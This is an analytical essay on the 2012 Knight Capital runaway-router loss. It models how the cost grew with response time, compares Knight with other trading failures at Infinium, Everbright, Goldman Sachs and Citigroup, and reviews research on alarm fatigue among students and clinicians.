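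John Allspaw, writing on Kitchen Soap, doubts that written procedures would have helped. He argues that nobody can prescribe a diagnosis in advance, and that engineers learn to handle escalating incidents through practice, improvisation and intuition. He is probably right about diagnosis, but the SEC wanted guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which is simpler. Knight could, for example, have told its engineers to disconnect SMARS if the 33 Account passed $20 million and nobody could explain the position within a minute. That rule would have limited how long they could search for the old code with the firm's money at risk, though it would not have helped them find it.

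Allspaw also asks whether the responders discussed what to do or acted individually, whether people outside the technology team directed them, and whether the symptoms resembled anything they had seen before. These questions remain unanswered. The answers would affect how one divides the 45 minutes between attribution, such as comparing systems to find the faulty one, and decision, such as waiting for a manager's permission to act once it is found. The public accounts do not separate the two.

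### The repair that spread the fault

During the search, staff removed the new Retail Liquidity Program code from the seven servers that had received it and were handling orders correctly. Those servers then went back to running the old software, in which the flag on an order started Power Peg.

Incoming orders still carried the flag after Knight removed the new code. Suppose 80 flagged orders reached SMARS and the router shared them equally among its eight servers. Before the removal, ten would have started Power Peg and the other 70 would have gone through normally. Afterwards, all 80 would have started it. New orders would therefore have set off runaway buying or selling at eight times the previous rate, in addition to whatever the eighth server was already doing. The SEC confirms that additional orders activated Power Peg on the other seven servers but does not say how many, so the real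 increase is unknown.

Rolling back, or returning to the previous version, was still a sensible idea. Allspaw doubts that anyone would be surprised if engineers who noticed a problem just after installing new code went back to the last version that worked. He thinks the SEC's order wrongly implies that this should be surprising. Knight's new software was the most recent change to SMARS, and the trouble had begun on the first morning of the program it was written for. The old version had run for years without anything similar. A rollback also lets engineers act before they understand a fault, which is useful when time is short.

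A rollback is safe only if the old software works on the orders it will now receive. SMARS had worked well for years while no live orders carried the flag. On 1 August live orders did carry it, so that record couldn't be used to predict how the old software would handle them. To foresee the danger, someone would have had to remember what the flag used to do and know that Power Peg was still on the servers.

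The stronger criticism is that Knight attempted the rollback while SMARS was connected to the market. If staff had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have done no further damage, and they could have tested the old version before reconnecting it. Allspaw's argument supports the choice of repair but not the decision to try it in live trading.

The failed repair also gave staff a clue. If the new code had been causing the bad orders, removing it should have reduced them, so an increase pointed to the old version. But staff could use this clue only if they could measure the flow of orders quickly, and PMON ran late in heavy trading. The next day, Knight Capital blamed the newly installed software and said it had since removed it, but did not mention that removing the new code had made the problem worse. Either Knight had not yet understood this or it chose a simpler explanation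 for the public.

### When the trading stopped, and who stopped it

The SEC says the faulty trading lasted approximately 45 minutes, while Silver-Greenberg and colleagues wrote that nobody at Knight managed to stop it for "more than a half-hour". Their analysis of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange suggests that both could be right. Volume peaked at six times the recent average at 9:58, then fell sharply, and was close to the average again at 10:15. The trading lasted about 30 minutes if counted to the start of the sharp fall, or 45 if counted until volume was nearly normal.

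Nanex put the end of the trading at the earlier time. In an explanation republished by Durden, a pseudonymous writer for the financial website ZeroHedge, the firm pointed to sudden drops in trading at 9:48 and 9:52, when it believed Knight had restarted its system. Nanex thought someone found and killed the faulty program just before an economic news release at 10:00.

Nanex inferred this from outside Knight, and its account of the cause conflicts with the SEC's. It thought Knight had accidentally released a program meant for testing its market-making software. The drops in trading may still have been real, even if Nanex was wrong about their cause. They could mark restarts, but no source inside Knight confirms this. No source gives a time for the rollback either, so the peak at 9:58 doesn't show when it happened or how much it contributed.

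The SEC's figure of 45 minutes is the better one for the whole episode, because the agency investigated Knight and ties the duration to a count of executions. Trading may well have slowed considerably before the end. Some of the extra volume after 9:58 could also have come from other traders reacting to the price swings.

Accounts also conflict on who stopped the trading. The SEC's order refers to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders", which suggests that the firm did so itself. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* reports that the exchange shut down Knight's trading after about 45 minutes, and the Journal's sources also say the exchange decided to shut the firm off.

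Both accounts could be true. The SEC writes that the defective server sent orders to several trading centres, and the New York Stock Exchange could refuse only the orders it received. Knight would have had to stop the rest. The SEC mentions the stop only in passing and does not discuss the exchange's part in it, so its wording is weak evidence against two press reports. The exchange probably did cut Knight off, but the public record does not establish whether Knight's engineers had already stopped the router.

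### About $10 million a minute

The simplest estimate of the cost of delay divides the loss evenly over the time. The $440 million that Knight first announced comes to just under $10 million for each of 45 minutes, and Popper used the figure of $10 million a minute on the day after the failure. Knight's final trading loss of $457.6 million gives $10.2 million a minute. If t is the number of minutes after 9:30 at which the router stops, the loss in millions of dollars is

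L(t) = 457.6 × t / 45.

Stopping after five minutes, at about the time of the exchange's first call, would have limited Knight's loss to $51 million. At this rate, the firm lost as much every 44 seconds as it had in the whole test-data incident of October 2011, and by about 9:48 it had lost as much as it earned before tax in all of 2011.

The average loss per minute depends on how long the damage lasted. If nearly all of it happened in the first 30 minutes, the average rises to about $15 million, and stopping at 9:35 would have limited the loss to $76 million.

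An early stop would have saved Knight more than the formula shows, because the average leaves out some of the harm. Wagner reported that Knight also took a $143 million charge for its weaker brand and competitive position and lost $764.3 million over the whole quarter. These costs did not build up minute by minute. Customers left and lenders worried because the trading loss was so large that Knight might fail, and a loss of $51 million would probably not have had the same effect.

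The exchange later reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30 percent from the start of trading, Bloomberg News reported. Knight had to honor almost all the trades the router had made.

### Why the early minutes were cheaper

The rate varied considerably over the morning. In the volume analysis by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, volume was only 12 percent above the recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third, long before the sixfold peak at 9:58. The exchange identified irregular trading in only about 140 of its stocks, but Knight traded them so heavily that the effect was visible in the exchange's total volume.

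These figures allow a rough correction, assuming that the extra volume was Knight's, that it rose in a straight line between the published points, and that each extra share cost the firm the same amount. The extra volume was 0.12 times the normal amount in the first minute and five times normal at 9:58. The first five minutes therefore account for about 6 percent of the total if the extra trading ended straight after the peak, or about 4 percent if it declined steadily until 10:15. On these assumptions, Knight would have lost between $18 million and $26 million, rather than $51 million, if it had stopped at 9:35.

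The correction probably goes too far. Stock trading is usually busiest just after the opening, so an extra 12 percent at 9:30 represents more shares than an extra 12 percent at 9:50. The straight line may also overstate trading in the middle of the period, since it implies that total volume by 10:00 was nearly four times the usual amount. *The Knight Fiasco* (Pisani, 2012) reports about 300 million shares shortly after 10:00 and describes this as well over twice the normal level. If the true figure was two and a half times, and trading ended soon after the peak, the first five minutes would account for about a tenth of the total. A stop at 9:35 would then have cost close to $48 million, almost the same as under the even model.

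Price impact, the change in a share's price caused by a trader's own buying or selling, is clearer evidence that the early minutes cost relatively little. A firm can usually buy its first few hundred shares at the current price, and only the later batches cost more.

*Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) measured this effect for the Knight episode. Stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose about 4 percent during the failure, and those in which it built large short positions fell about as much. The stocks also became much less liquid, so a trade of a given size cost more. Prices and the gap between bids and offers took a day to return to normal. A 4 percent price difference on the full $6.65 billion position would be about $266 million, but Knight would have paid somewhat less because it made some of its trades before prices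 had moved the full 4 percent.

The rest of the loss must have come largely from closing the position. Knight had to do this quickly, in stocks that were harder than usual to trade. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Other traders also added to the loss. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* describes big investors who noticed the unusually large trades and moved quickly to profit from them. The longer Knight's orders continued, the more time these investors had to trade against Knight.

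Knight may also have lost money by trading back and forth. International Business Times quotes Nanex, which believed that Knight was losing about 15 cents on every pair of trades in the stock EXC, 40 times a second. Nanex presumably meant 15 cents a share. At 100 shares a trade, that is $15 a pair, or $36,000 a minute. But even if all 4 million of Knight's executions had belonged to such pairs, the total loss would have been only about $30 million. The example also conflicts with Nanex's explanation republished by Durden, which lists EXC among the stocks where Knight was probably trading with itself and so losing nothing.

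Most of the loss therefore came from the positions, and it should have grown faster than they did. Suppose that Knight's positions grew evenly and that the price impact was proportional to their size. A position twice as large would then lose twice as much per share, on twice as many shares, and so four times as much in total. The loss would follow the square of the time:

L(t) = 457.6 × (t / 45)².

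Under this formula, the first minute costs about $230,000 and the last about $20 million. Actual price impact may grow more slowly, so the formula gives a low estimate for the early minutes. The table compares the three models.

| Router stopped at | Even rate | In proportion to extra volume | In proportion to the square of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:35 | $51 million | $18–26 million | $6 million |
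| 9:40 | $102 million | $53–77 million | $23 million |
| 9:50 | $203 million | $167–241 million | $90 million |
| 10:00 | $305 million | $334–458 million | $203 million |
| 10:15 | $458 million | $458 million | $458 million |

If Knight had stopped trading at 9:35, its loss in every model would not have been much more than $50 million, unless nearly all the damage occurred at an even rate in the first 30 minutes. Knight had earned several times that amount in the previous year, so its staff noticed the fault while the firm could still afford the loss. Nearly nine-tenths or more of the loss came after the exchange's first call.

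### A limit that would have lasted seconds

Knight set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position (the combined size of its long and short positions), but no automatic control enforced the limit.

The positions reached $6.65 billion in about 2,700 seconds, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, they would have crossed an enforced $2 million limit in less than a second. With the slower start in the volume analysis, and on the straight-line assumption, they would have grown by $7 million to $10 million in the first minute and crossed the limit after 12 to 18 seconds. Steady growth would have put $150 million on PMON after a minute, so the much smaller early positions help explain why people might not have grasped the scale at once.

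If the limit had stopped SMARS at exactly $2 million and Knight had lost 7 percent of that position, as it did on the final one, it would have lost about $140,000. A real control would have let through some orders already on their way to an exchange. At the average pace, a ten-second delay would have added about $25 million to the position and $1.7 million to the loss. The true loss would have been lower, because so small a position would have moved prices less.

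The $2 million limit might not have been practical. Some of the positions in the 33 Account were presumably legitimate, and the SEC does not say how often the total passed the limit on an ordinary day. If it did so regularly, an automatic stop would have interrupted customers for no reason, and Knight would have had to raise the limit or separate the positions. Knight had plenty of room to raise it, since a limit of $50 million, 25 times as high, would still have been reached in 20 seconds at the average pace and perhaps two minutes at the slower one.

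### Stopping did not require a diagnosis

Knight took at most five of the 45 minutes to detect the problem. It spent the remaining time, at least 25 minutes and probably about 40, looking for the cause, deciding what to do and acting on that decision.

Disconnecting SMARS need not have taken long. Securities professionals told Bloomberg News that firms can typically disable a trading program instantly, and David Lauer, a former trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a one- or two-minute delay would have surprised him. None of them was describing Knight's systems, and nobody has published how its engineers would have disconnected SMARS or whether they had practised it. But Knight's staff removed software from seven servers during the same period, which is harder than disconnecting them.

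The rollback also shows that attribution can explain only part of the delay. Staff removed code from SMARS, so by then they must at least have suspected it, and that correct suspicion was all that attribution required. They blamed the wrong version of the software, but they did not need to identify the right one to disconnect all eight servers. If the drops that Nanex saw at 9:48 and 9:52 were restarts of SMARS, staff had settled on the router within 18 minutes and then spent at least another ten trying to repair it. Without a time for the rollback, the split between attribution and decision remains uncertain, but some of the delay clearly came after staff had enough information to stop the router.

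Knight could also have disconnected everything before it suspected SMARS, at a low cost compared with the loss. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak give Knight's revenue for the second quarter of 2012 as $289.3 million. Spread over 63 trading days, that is $4.6 million a day, or about $12,000 for each minute of regular trading. Even in the lowest of the three models, the fault cost an average of more than $1 million a minute during the first five minutes, nearly 100 times as much. By that measure, halting the whole firm on suspicion would have been worthwhile even with dozens of false alarms for every real fault.

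Besides losing revenue, a halt would have left Knight unable to adjust its ordinary positions, and brokers might have permanently sent their orders elsewhere. Its managers also did not know that morning how much the fault was costing, and a delayed position screen would have led them to underestimate it. They had good reason to hesitate for a minute or two. But after half an hour of unexplained trading and several calls from the exchange, a halt was the smaller risk. Continuing to trade did not keep customers' orders at Knight anyway, because later that day the firm had to tell them to send their orders elsewhere.

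## How long people took to stop other trading failures

Knight's 45 minutes seem long compared with other trading failures for which regulators or exchanges have published times. In February 2010, Infinium Capital Management, a high-speed trading firm, mistakenly bought about $355 million of oil futures in 24 seconds. Three months later, US share prices began to recover from the Flash Crash just after an automatic five-second trading pause. These short episodes are weak evidence that people can stop a machine in seconds, because nobody has shown that a person ended either of them. People did have to step in at Goldman Sachs in 2013 and Citigroup in 2022, and those failures lasted for minutes.

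### Bursts that ended in seconds

On 3 February 2010 an Infinium trader was testing a new strategy in the live market. It was meant to trade an energy fund against crude oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at an agreed price on a later date. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports in its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) that the program entered 6,767 orders in about three seconds, starting at 1:26:28 p.m. Each order was to buy one contract. By 1:26:52 Infinium had bought 4,612 contracts, and the other 2,155 orders never traded.

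Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so at the prices in the notice Infinium was buying about $15 million of oil a second. Knight's router built its position at an average of $2.5 million a second and would have needed nearly two and a half minutes to build one the size of Infinium's. Knight's position became so large because the router ran for so long, not because it traded unusually fast.

Infinium had at least three automatic safeguards that might have stopped the program almost at once, and all of them failed:

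- A cap on the size of each order had no effect, because every order was for only one contract.
- A cap on the total number of contracts used values meant for the energy fund. Someone had configured the strategy the wrong way round, so the cap did not catch the oil purchases.
- Another system was supposed to shut down trading at ten fills a second. Infinium averaged about 190, but the system did not work that day. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the trader says that he had relied on it and that it had worked many times before.

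Infinium's rules called for six to eight weeks of testing on past data, but the final version of this program, written the night before, had been tested for one or two hours.

Press accounts say Infinium took either five or 24 seconds to kill the program. Reuters' *Runaway algo shows new rules needed* (2010) gives the shorter figure and reports a loss of a million dollars in about one second. The times in the exchange's notice suggest how both figures could have arisen. The program sent its orders in about three seconds, and some stayed in the market for up to 21 more, so the 24 seconds are the time until the buying ended. They don't show that a person noticed the fault and switched the program off, and the notice doesn't identify who or what cancelled the remaining orders. Even someone who pressed a button two seconds after the first order would have been too late to stop about 4,500 of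 the 6,767 orders.

The reported loss is at least plausible. Infinium paid between $76.67 and $77.45 a barrel, so if it could resell at the lower price, it would have lost at most $3.6 million.

Infinium had already had a similar accident with stock index futures. On 28 October 2009 another of its automated systems placed an order to sell 136 contracts on the Nasdaq 100 index, then repeatedly raised the quantity and cut the price to whatever buyers were offering. It then entered about 55 more sell orders. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) on that episode, Infinium sold 6,958 contracts in seven seconds, and the price fell by about 1.6 percent. At $20 per index point, the contracts were worth about $237 million. The notice again does not record what ended the selling. Someone at Infinium then called the exchange to invoke its policy on mistaken trades, and the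 exchange adjusted the price of 763 contracts.

The burst of orders at Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, was even shorter. On 16 August 2013, a fault in its program for trading exchange-traded funds against the shares they hold produced 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds. The software that passed orders to the Shanghai exchange did not properly check whether the firm had the money to pay for them. It sent out orders worth 23.4 billion yuan, of which about 7.3 billion yuan traded, and the Shanghai index jumped by more than 5 percent within minutes.

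No one could have intervened during those two seconds. Everbright's staff had time to think afterwards, but their decisions cost the firm more than the fault had. That afternoon, Everbright began selling index futures and fund shares to protect itself against a fall in prices before telling the public that its mistake had caused the morning's rally. China's securities regulator treated this as insider trading and took 523 million yuan in fines and confiscated gains, compared with a trading loss of about 194 million yuan. Infinium made a less serious mistake during its clean-up in February 2010, when an employee selling off part of the oil position entered orders under a colleague's user ID, which broke another exchange rule.

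### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was a market-wide fall that could happen without any single firm's software breaking down. US share indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

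That afternoon an investment fund was using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion. Buyers were withdrawing during this time, and by 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

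At that moment the exchange's Stop Logic software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade press account of the official report, says that selling pressure eased after the pause, buying interest increased and prices steadied. Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month show the E-mini down 9.18 percent at its lowest point, between 2:45 and 2:47, and down 5.12 percent at 3:00.

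CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' slides also show the rebound starting at the pause. Still, a single event can't show whether buyers would have come back without a pause once prices had fallen far enough.

The pause worked even though five seconds is far too short for anyone to discover why a market is falling. The software acted on prices alone. Of the four stages of response time, it skipped attribution, and the decision was programmed in advance. The pause also left the cause in place, and the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. A second shortage of buyers, in individual stocks, began at about the time of the pause.

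A price trigger of this kind would probably have helped Knight less. Knight's purchases and sales were spread over 154 stocks and largely offset each other, so no single stock's price reflected the loss, and the existing halts for individual stocks paused trading in only five.

### Goldman's lifted blocks and Citigroup's pop-up

Goldman Sachs's automatic blocks worked on 20 August 2013, but an employee kept lifting them. The bank had introduced software to match its own options orders with those of clients. (An option is the right to buy or sell something at a set price.) Goldman's orders were contingent, meaning they were supposed to stay inside the bank until a client's order matched them. According to the SEC's settlement announcement (2015), a configuration error turned them into live orders priced at $1 each. Goldman sent about 16,000 of these to the exchanges in less than an hour, before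 regular trading began. Like Knight, it settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Goldman's circuit breakers shut off outgoing options orders when messages exceeded a set rate. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted several of these blocks by hand. He did so because he believed he had the authority and no one objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that Goldman had switched on the new software the day before without telling Mission Control, and that the options traders had not authorised the employee to lift the blocks.

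The employee did not know about the new software, so he had less reason to suspect a fault. He may have taken the burst of messages for a busy morning and seen the blocks as an obstacle to clients' business. The blocks gave the bank time to respond, but nobody had made clear who should respond or what they should do. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on the circuit breakers and that the responsible staff did not fully understand them.

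Other people at Goldman did recognise the fault. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, the bank stopped creating orders before the market opened and began cancelling those already sent. Yet Mission Control continued to lift the blocks until two minutes after the open. The blocks may also have held back cancellations, which would have been a good reason to lift them at that stage, though the published explanations don't mention this. If they didn't, one part of the bank was trying to withdraw the orders while another was letting messages through.

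Cancelling the orders took too long, and about 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the open. SEC Actions puts the potential loss at $500 million and the actual loss at about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the New York Stock Exchange's two options markets cancelled roughly 80 percent of the erroneous contracts traded there.

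Goldman's final loss was therefore less than 8 percent of what it might have been. The same reduction would have cut Knight's loss from $457.6 million to about $35 million, but the exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. A firm's loss depends on the rules for mistaken trades as well as on how quickly its staff respond, so comparing losses doesn't show whose staff responded better.

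On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered the number in the wrong field, which created an order worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. Citigroup's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the rest of the day.

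The trader cancelled the order after about a quarter of an hour, by which time the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and two British regulators later fined it £61.6 million in total. The trader had placed the order himself, so he did not need to investigate which system was at fault. He still took that long because he first had to realise that the order was wrong.

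Because the program sold gradually, only about 0.7 percent of the order that reached it had traded when the trader cancelled, despite that delay. Had the program sent everything out in two seconds, as Everbright's did, he would have cancelled too late.

### Seconds and minutes compared

The table sets these cases beside Knight's two failures. "Not published" means that the official findings do not give the information.

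| Failure | Fault | Time to notice | Time to stop | Who or what stopped it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinium, 28 October 2009 | Program kept enlarging and repricing sell orders | Not published | 9 seconds | Not published | Not published |
| Infinium, 3 February 2010 | New strategy configured the wrong way round | Not published | About 3 seconds for new orders, 24 for purchases | Not published | About $1 million (Reuters) |
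| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Heavy selling with few buyers | Automatic | Pause about 13 minutes after the large sale began | Exchange software | No single figure |
| Knight, October 2011 | Test data left in use | Not published | Not published | Not published | Nearly $7.5 million |
| Knight, 1 August 2012 | Old code on one server | At most 5 minutes after the open | About 45 minutes | Knight, the exchange or both | $457.6 million |
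| Everbright, 16 August 2013 | Faulty order program, no proper funds check | Minutes | 2 seconds for new orders | The burst ended | About 194 million yuan |
| Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013 | Internal orders sent out at $1 | Less than an hour, before the open | New orders before the open, trades minutes after it | Goldman staff | About $38 million |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Wrong number in an order | Up to about 15 minutes | About 15 minutes | The trader | About $48 million |

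The short and long episodes differ most clearly in whether the fault could end without human intervention. Everbright's program had a finite batch of orders and stopped once it had sent them. Infinium's may have been similar, since it entered nearly 7,000 orders in three seconds and then no more. Knight's old code had no such limit, so the length of the episode depended on how quickly people stopped it.

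An open-ended fault is probably easier to stop if one person knows what is running and can switch it off. Citigroup's trader could do both, as could the Infinium trader who was testing his own strategy. At Knight, some people could see the positions and others could stop the router. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Citigroup's error was simpler than Knight's and involved a single order.

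Stopping would also have disrupted customers more at some firms than at others. Infinium's test strategy served no customers, and Everbright's program traded for the firm itself, so switching off either would have interrupted nobody. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted customers' orders. Goldman faced a similar conflict, since every block Mission Control left in place also held up legitimate orders.

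Automatic stops acted fastest, but they failed in different ways. Infinium's size cap measured the wrong thing, its cap on contracts used the wrong values, and its limit on fills did not work. Goldman's blocks worked until a person overrode them. The bank also calculated its capital usage only once every 30 minutes, a weakness the SEC treated as separate from the options failure. At Knight's average pace, a firm could build a position of about $4.4 billion in 30 minutes.

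### Repairs that fixed only the last fault

Several of these firms had a smaller failure first. In October 2011, Knight lost money because test data had been left in use at its Lead Market Making desk. The SEC found that after this and other incidents Knight "reacted to the events narrowly" and did not adequately consider why its controls had failed to limit the harm. It also found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

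Nine months before the 2012 loss, one of Knight's repairs made the desk's system stop quoting after an execution, but Knight applied the idea only to that system. A comparable rule in SMARS, halting any parent order whose executions exceeded its size, would have stopped the old code at the eleventh child order in the earlier example of a 1,000-share order.

Knight's paperwork made it harder to spread such lessons. The firm kept a written description of its controls, as the Market Access Rule required, but did not add the Lead Market Making desk until July 2012, after the desk had had several erroneous trade events in the previous months. Until then, staff who used the document to review the firm's controls would not have found the desk in it.

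Infinium's response to its first known fault was narrower still. When the index futures system sent mistaken orders on 7 October 2009, the firm told its traders verbally to disable the function responsible until it could rebuild the software. It took no further action, and three weeks later the same system sold the 6,958 contracts. The instruction relied on every trader remembering it each day, when someone could have disabled the function once in the software.

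A repair can also cause the next failure. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published interviews with more than 30 firms involved in high-speed trading. One trading firm told the bank that it had lost control of an algorithm twice. After the first incident it added checks on order size and credit, but its fix for the original error introduced a bug that caused the second. Knight's attempted rollback on 1 August similarly caused further failure within minutes.

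### Faults that stayed private

The Chicago Fed's interviews are also the best available guide to how common such faults were. Of the nine firms that traded for themselves, six had either had an algorithm go out of control or become caught up in another firm's, so fewer than six may have had a runaway algorithm of their own. The count could also be too low, because firms have little reason to volunteer their mistakes. One acknowledged that an error in its automated system had affected prices but declined to give details.

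All nine firms told the Chicago Fed that they checked order sizes and position limits before trading and that they had a kill switch. Most limited the rate of orders, though only about half checked prices. Most applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Their faults either got past the controls or ended before causing enough damage to attract a regulator's attention, but the interviews do not show which.

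The public cases are a skewed sample because regulators publish an account when a firm has broken a rule or disturbed the market, which is more likely if a fault has run for a while. If trading firms had 100 such faults in a year, stopped 95 within seconds with almost no loss, and only the other five became public, an outsider might conclude that people nearly always respond too late. The same five cases would be published if firms had only ten faults and failed to stop half of them that quickly.

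Some costly failures become public only by accident. The SEC described a $7.5 million loss at Knight in an order about a different failure that cost some 60 times as much, and CME published its findings on Infinium's two episodes about two years after they happened. The known cases can show how a response went wrong once a fault had become serious, but not how long people typically take to respond or what proportion of faults they catch. They also understate what automatic limits achieve, because a blocked order leaves no loss to investigate.

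## Studies of why people ignore alerts

Laboratory researchers can measure how often people respond to warnings because they can count every alarm, including those that people ignore. Public accounts of trading failures don't allow this, because nobody publishes the warnings that weren't followed by a failure. Most of the laboratory studies used students doing simulated jobs, so applying the results to a trading firm requires some care. The results suggest that ignoring an alarm is often a reasonable response to earlier alarms.

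### Alarms that are right a quarter of the time

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms like those in an airliner's cockpit. The researchers made 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms true. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a habit called probability matching. The other 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his doctoral dissertation on the experiment, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on response rates.

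Matching is a poor strategy if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person cannot tell which. Ignoring all of them gives 75 correct decisions. Responding to 25 at random gives about 63 on average, because most responses go to false alarms and most true alarms get no response.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people that found more all-or-nothing behaviour. In the first, 56 students did arithmetic while a simulated chemical plant's control system flagged containers as bad. They had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back. Between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

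On average, students responded to about 16 percent of alarms when 10 percent were true, and to nearly all when at least 70 percent were. Individual students varied more than these averages, which resemble matching, would suggest. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

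Training may explain the difference from Bliss's result. Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice decisions, sounded a buzzer after each wrong one and then showed them exactly how reliable the alarms were. People at work seldom get such clear information, and Knight's staff would have had to judge from memory how reliable their e-mails were.

The students also gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so ignoring an alarm that was probably false made sense. The two kinds of mistake were far less equal at Knight. If p is the chance that a warning is real, L the loss that acting on it would prevent and c the cost of looking into it, looking is worthwhile when

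p × L > c.

If checking an e-mail took $100 of an engineer's time and a real warning would have saved $10 million, checking every e-mail would have been worthwhile even if only one in 50,000 was a real warning. But the people on Knight's mailing list had no way to estimate how much a real warning would save.

### Why a good detector still gives false alarms

An automated detector can be very sensitive and still be wrong most times it sounds, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common real faults are. If b is the share of checks that take place during a real fault, h the share of those that set off an alarm, and f the share of normal checks that set one off by mistake, then the proportion of alarms that are true is

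hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

A monitor that checks an order router once a minute would make roughly 100,000 checks in a year of regular trading. If ten of those checks fell during a real fault and the monitor caught 99 percent of faults, it would give 9.9 true alarms a year on average. The table shows how many false alarms it would also give.

| Normal checks that set off an alarm | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
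|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 9.9 | 100 | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 9.9 | 10 | 50 percent |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would give staff about four false alarms every trading day and one true alarm every five weeks. Catching the last 1 percent of faults would hardly change this. Only a much lower false-alarm rate would make the alarms believable.

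Manzey and colleagues used this effect to set up their groups. In every group, the alarm system caught 80 percent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. By the formula, 10 percent of alarms would be true if about 5 percent of containers were bad, and 90 percent would be true if about 82 percent were bad. Students ignored or trusted the same detector depending on how common bad containers were.

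People also respond more slowly when alerts are unreliable. Manzey and colleagues report that in an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25 percent were.

The base rate matters less for a message that reports a definite event. No live order should have reached Power Peg, so every e-mail saying that one had could have been correct. But people who don't open a message have to judge it by its type. If Knight's systems had sent 200 harmless rejects (an invented number) every trading day, the 97 e-mails about Power Peg would have been about 0.2 percent of the year's total. Staff could have correctly believed that rejects were usually harmless and still misjudged these.

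### When people can check an alarm

Students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment could not check whether an alarm was true. The researchers then gave 80 new students a button that showed reliable data on the container, though using it took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared, and students kept checking even when nine checks in ten found nothing. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10 or 30 percent of the time, only two ignored more than half in the later part of the experiment, and none ignored more than 90 percent.

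Making the check slower had little effect. When it took about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Adding another task showed that the benefit of checking depended on workload. Checking also reduced the amount of arithmetic students completed. Those with unreliable alarms did about a fifth less than those in the first experiment, who had no way to check.

This is the most useful laboratory result for a firm like Knight, because it suggests that people will tolerate many false alarms if they can deal with each one quickly. An engineer who opened one of the 97 e-mails had no quick way to do that. To test the warning, he would have had to know what Power Peg was and compare the software on eight servers. A link to a list of the version on each server would have let him compare them in seconds.

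Still, the students knew that each alarm was meant for them and which button to press, whereas an e-mail to a group gives no particular person a reason to look into it.

### Doctors who dismiss drug warnings

Hospitals and clinics offer the best field evidence because their software records both the warning and the response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of electronic warnings. Many of those overrides are justified, so the figures are not error rates.

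Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The data cover about 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of the drug warnings.

For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, their likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30 percent lower. If a clinician with three reminders a visit accepted 20 percent, one with four would accept 14 percent. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Repeats made up 26 percent of a typical clinician's reminders and 32 percent of the drug warnings.

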